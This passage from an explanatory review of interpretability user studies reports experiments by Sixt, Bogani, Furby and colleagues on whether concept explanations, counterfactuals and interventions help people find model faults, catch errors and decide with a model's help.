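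Explanations helped more when labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so these results don't prove that language models ignore explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes, using several language models, and including explanations that only reveal the label as a comparison. Both objections apply less to the student networks in Pruthi and colleagues' automated test, because those networks had to learn the task from the model's outputs and received no explanations during the test.

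Even with these improvements, a language model would be a poor substitute for Ramaswamy and colleagues' crowdworkers. It can read 32 concepts as easily as 8, so its score would probably not show that people struggle with long lists.

### Finding out what a model relies on

Developers often want an explanation to reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't. They could also look for such faults without an explanation, by comparing inputs with the model's outputs. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations are better than this baseline.

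Researchers trained a network to distinguish two invented animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' color and the shape of their blocks were also related to the label. The researchers could change one property at a time, so they knew what the network relied on. Changing the leg position changed the label in 42% of images, color in 7% and block shape in 4%. The background color and the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

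Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and analyzed the answers of 192. Each person used one of three displays to decide which properties were relevant to the network. The baseline was a grid of 50 images sorted by the network's output. The second display showed counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered step by step to change the output. The third showed concepts that an algorithm had found inside the network. Each concept appeared as a row of images with highlighted regions, without a name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

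| Display | Overall | Legs | Color | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted images | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Four fifths of those who saw them thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were not. Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted images overall. They made the reliance on color easier to find, but they also changed the background slightly, so some people concluded that it was relevant.

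This is evidence against unnamed concepts, but not against a bottleneck that displays named ones such as "striped chest". Like a heatmap, the display could not separate color from block shape, because both occupy the same highlighted part of the image. People also expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and several were confused when the whole animal was highlighted. The discovered concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output, so even someone who understood them would have learned little.

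Many participants made a different mistake, whichever display they used. They reasoned that color could not be relevant because both animals came in both colors. Most people who expected a rule to hold for every image missed the role of color. Readers of a linear formula could make the same mistake, since other concepts will often outweigh one with a moderate weight.

People who know about a fault may still not act on it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

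### Catching the model's errors

Bogani and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks with 705 people. In one experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified birds in photographs from CUB as one of two sparrow species. Each model used six concepts, such as time pressure for the emails and a striped chest for the birds.

Each person classified ten emails or ten birds. The model had classified eight of them correctly and two incorrectly, though participants didn't know which. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to four levels of support:

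- no help
- the model's label
- the label and six boxes showing which concepts the model had detected
- the same boxes, which people could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed

Nobody learned whether their answers were right, which is also normal when people use such systems at work.

The researchers made the concepts as useful as they could. They removed senders' addresses from the emails so that people would not rely on evidence the model did not have. They chose only photographs that clearly showed every relevant part of the bird, and checked the concept labels by hand. The explanation was still incomplete, because a box showed only whether the model had detected a concept, while the model's label also depended on how strongly the concept was detected. The instructions warned people that the same boxes could therefore come with different labels.

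On emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). Seeing the concepts evidently helped some people reject wrong labels. It does not seem to have made them doubt correct ones, because the overall averages imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right. But the model got only two emails in ten wrong, so the 13-point gain on those emails adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy.

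This advantage did not appear with the sparrows. Judging from the averages, for the birds that the model got wrong, people with no help were right roughly 70% of the time, people who saw only the label about 55%, and people who saw fixed concepts about half the time. The difference between no help and fixed concepts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Most people can recognize a suspicious email but not a Le Conte's sparrow, so they may have had less reason to doubt the model about the birds. A list of detected features may also have made a wrong label more convincing.

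Wrong concepts can also lead people to reject a correct label. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment, people who could not change the concepts became less likely to accept a correct label as the number of wrong concepts increased. This did not happen to people who could change them. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042), but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself.

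### Deciding with the model's help

The table shows how often people in Bogani and colleagues' experiments gave the right answer overall. The model alone would have been right 80% of the time.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, all three forms of support were significantly better than no help but did not differ significantly from each other, so most of the benefit came from the label. With the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, and their lead over the label-only group was not significant.

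The comparison with no help is less certain for the sparrows. Many people in that group failed attention checks and the researchers excluded them, so those who remained may have been unusually careful. To replace the excluded people, the researchers stopped assigning participants at random after the first 400. The results were the same when they analyzed only those 400.

People mostly used interventions as intended. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. The gap was smaller in the email experiment, at 22% and 9%, which is consistent with an email's tone being more open to disagreement.

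Changing concepts was associated with better decisions only for the sparrows. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Of the people who could change concepts, 36% with emails and 35% with sparrows never did. Excluding them raises the average accuracy with changeable concepts in the sparrow experiment to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone (p = 0.049).

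People who click on concepts may simply be more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the people who never clicked made no difference with the emails, where motivation should have mattered too. People who clicked for some birds were also right more often about those birds than about the others. Neither point is conclusive, because motivation may matter more on an unfamiliar task, and people may have clicked mainly when they could see what was wrong.

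Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people use the interventions. This is plausible, but two experiments aren't enough to separate these conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar than the email task and based on clearer concepts.

The email model also detected some concepts very badly. On a test set of 1,000 emails, it found only 7% of the requests to open or use an attachment and 24% of the requests for a reply. Yet 92.3% of its labels were right, because the other concepts were usually enough. Someone who received the phishing email from the running example would probably see a grey box for the attachment request. They could correct it with a click, but they might also conclude that the model can't interpret emails correctly.

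Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, ran two smaller studies. In one, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a concept bottleneck. Its concepts described facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. For some people the model was right 99% of the time in tests, and for others 81%. The table shows how often people chose the move that a strategy guide recommends. In an opening game without advice, they did so 74% of the time.

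| Support | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Advice and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Changeable concepts, left unchanged | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changeable concepts, changed at least once | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Concepts improved people's moves (p = 0.042). Interventions seemed to help only with the less accurate model, and their overall effect was not significant. Each group had about 13 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Bogani and colleagues also point out that people had to set yes-or-no concepts with a continuous slider, which may have confused them.

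People who changed concepts agreed with the model more often (87% of moves compared with 77%) but did not play significantly better. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that changing concepts can make people trust a model too much. A person who changes the concepts until the model recommends the move they already had in mind may take the recommendation as confirmation.

In the other study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs, seven of which the model diagnosed correctly. Seven participants changed concepts, and they were right about as often as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed a concept and 82% of the time when they didn't. Furby and colleagues take the lower figure, which is close to the model's accuracy, as a sign that interventions gave people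 a more realistic level of trust. But doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Agreeing with the model 66% of the time is also no advantage unless the model is right in those cases.

The doctors' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but they did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Koh and colleagues had found large improvements when they simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with values from the dataset. People, by contrast, change only two or three concepts at a time, and often they are not correcting anything. In the blackjack study, Furby and colleagues counted only 83 of 243 changes as plain corrections. In the rest, people chose intermediate values or moved the same slider repeatedly, apparently to see how the model would react. Furby and colleagues also suggest that the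 models weight concepts differently than people do, so a correct change may not have the effect a doctor expects.

### Why liking an explanation does not predict using it well

Asking people to rate explanations is much easier than measuring how they use them. But people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, so their ratings mostly measure how plausible it is, as in Panousis and Marcos's study of trust.

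In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people also gave better ratings to rules that were quicker to use, even though accuracy hardly varied. The participants were crowdworkers paid a fixed amount, so quicker rules raised their hourly wage.

People may even be satisfied without an explanation. Furby and colleagues asked the blackjack players to rate how well the system had explained itself. The average rating was 0.74 out of 1 both for players who had received only the more accurate model's advice and for those who could also see and change that model's concepts.

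Preferences between kinds of explanation can be misleading in the same way. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concepts to heatmaps and example images because concepts resemble human reasoning. In their own experiment, concepts helped people predict the classifier's output barely better than example images did. Asked how many concepts an explanation should have, 54% of people chose 16 or 32, although people predicted the output no better with those numbers than with 8.

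A useful explanation can also lower people's opinion of a model. In the sparrow experiment, people who used the interventions were right more often than people who saw only the label, but they agreed less that the system can do the task better than a novice (a median rating of 4 out of 7, compared with 5). Checking the concepts had probably shown them mistakes that were not visible from the label alone.
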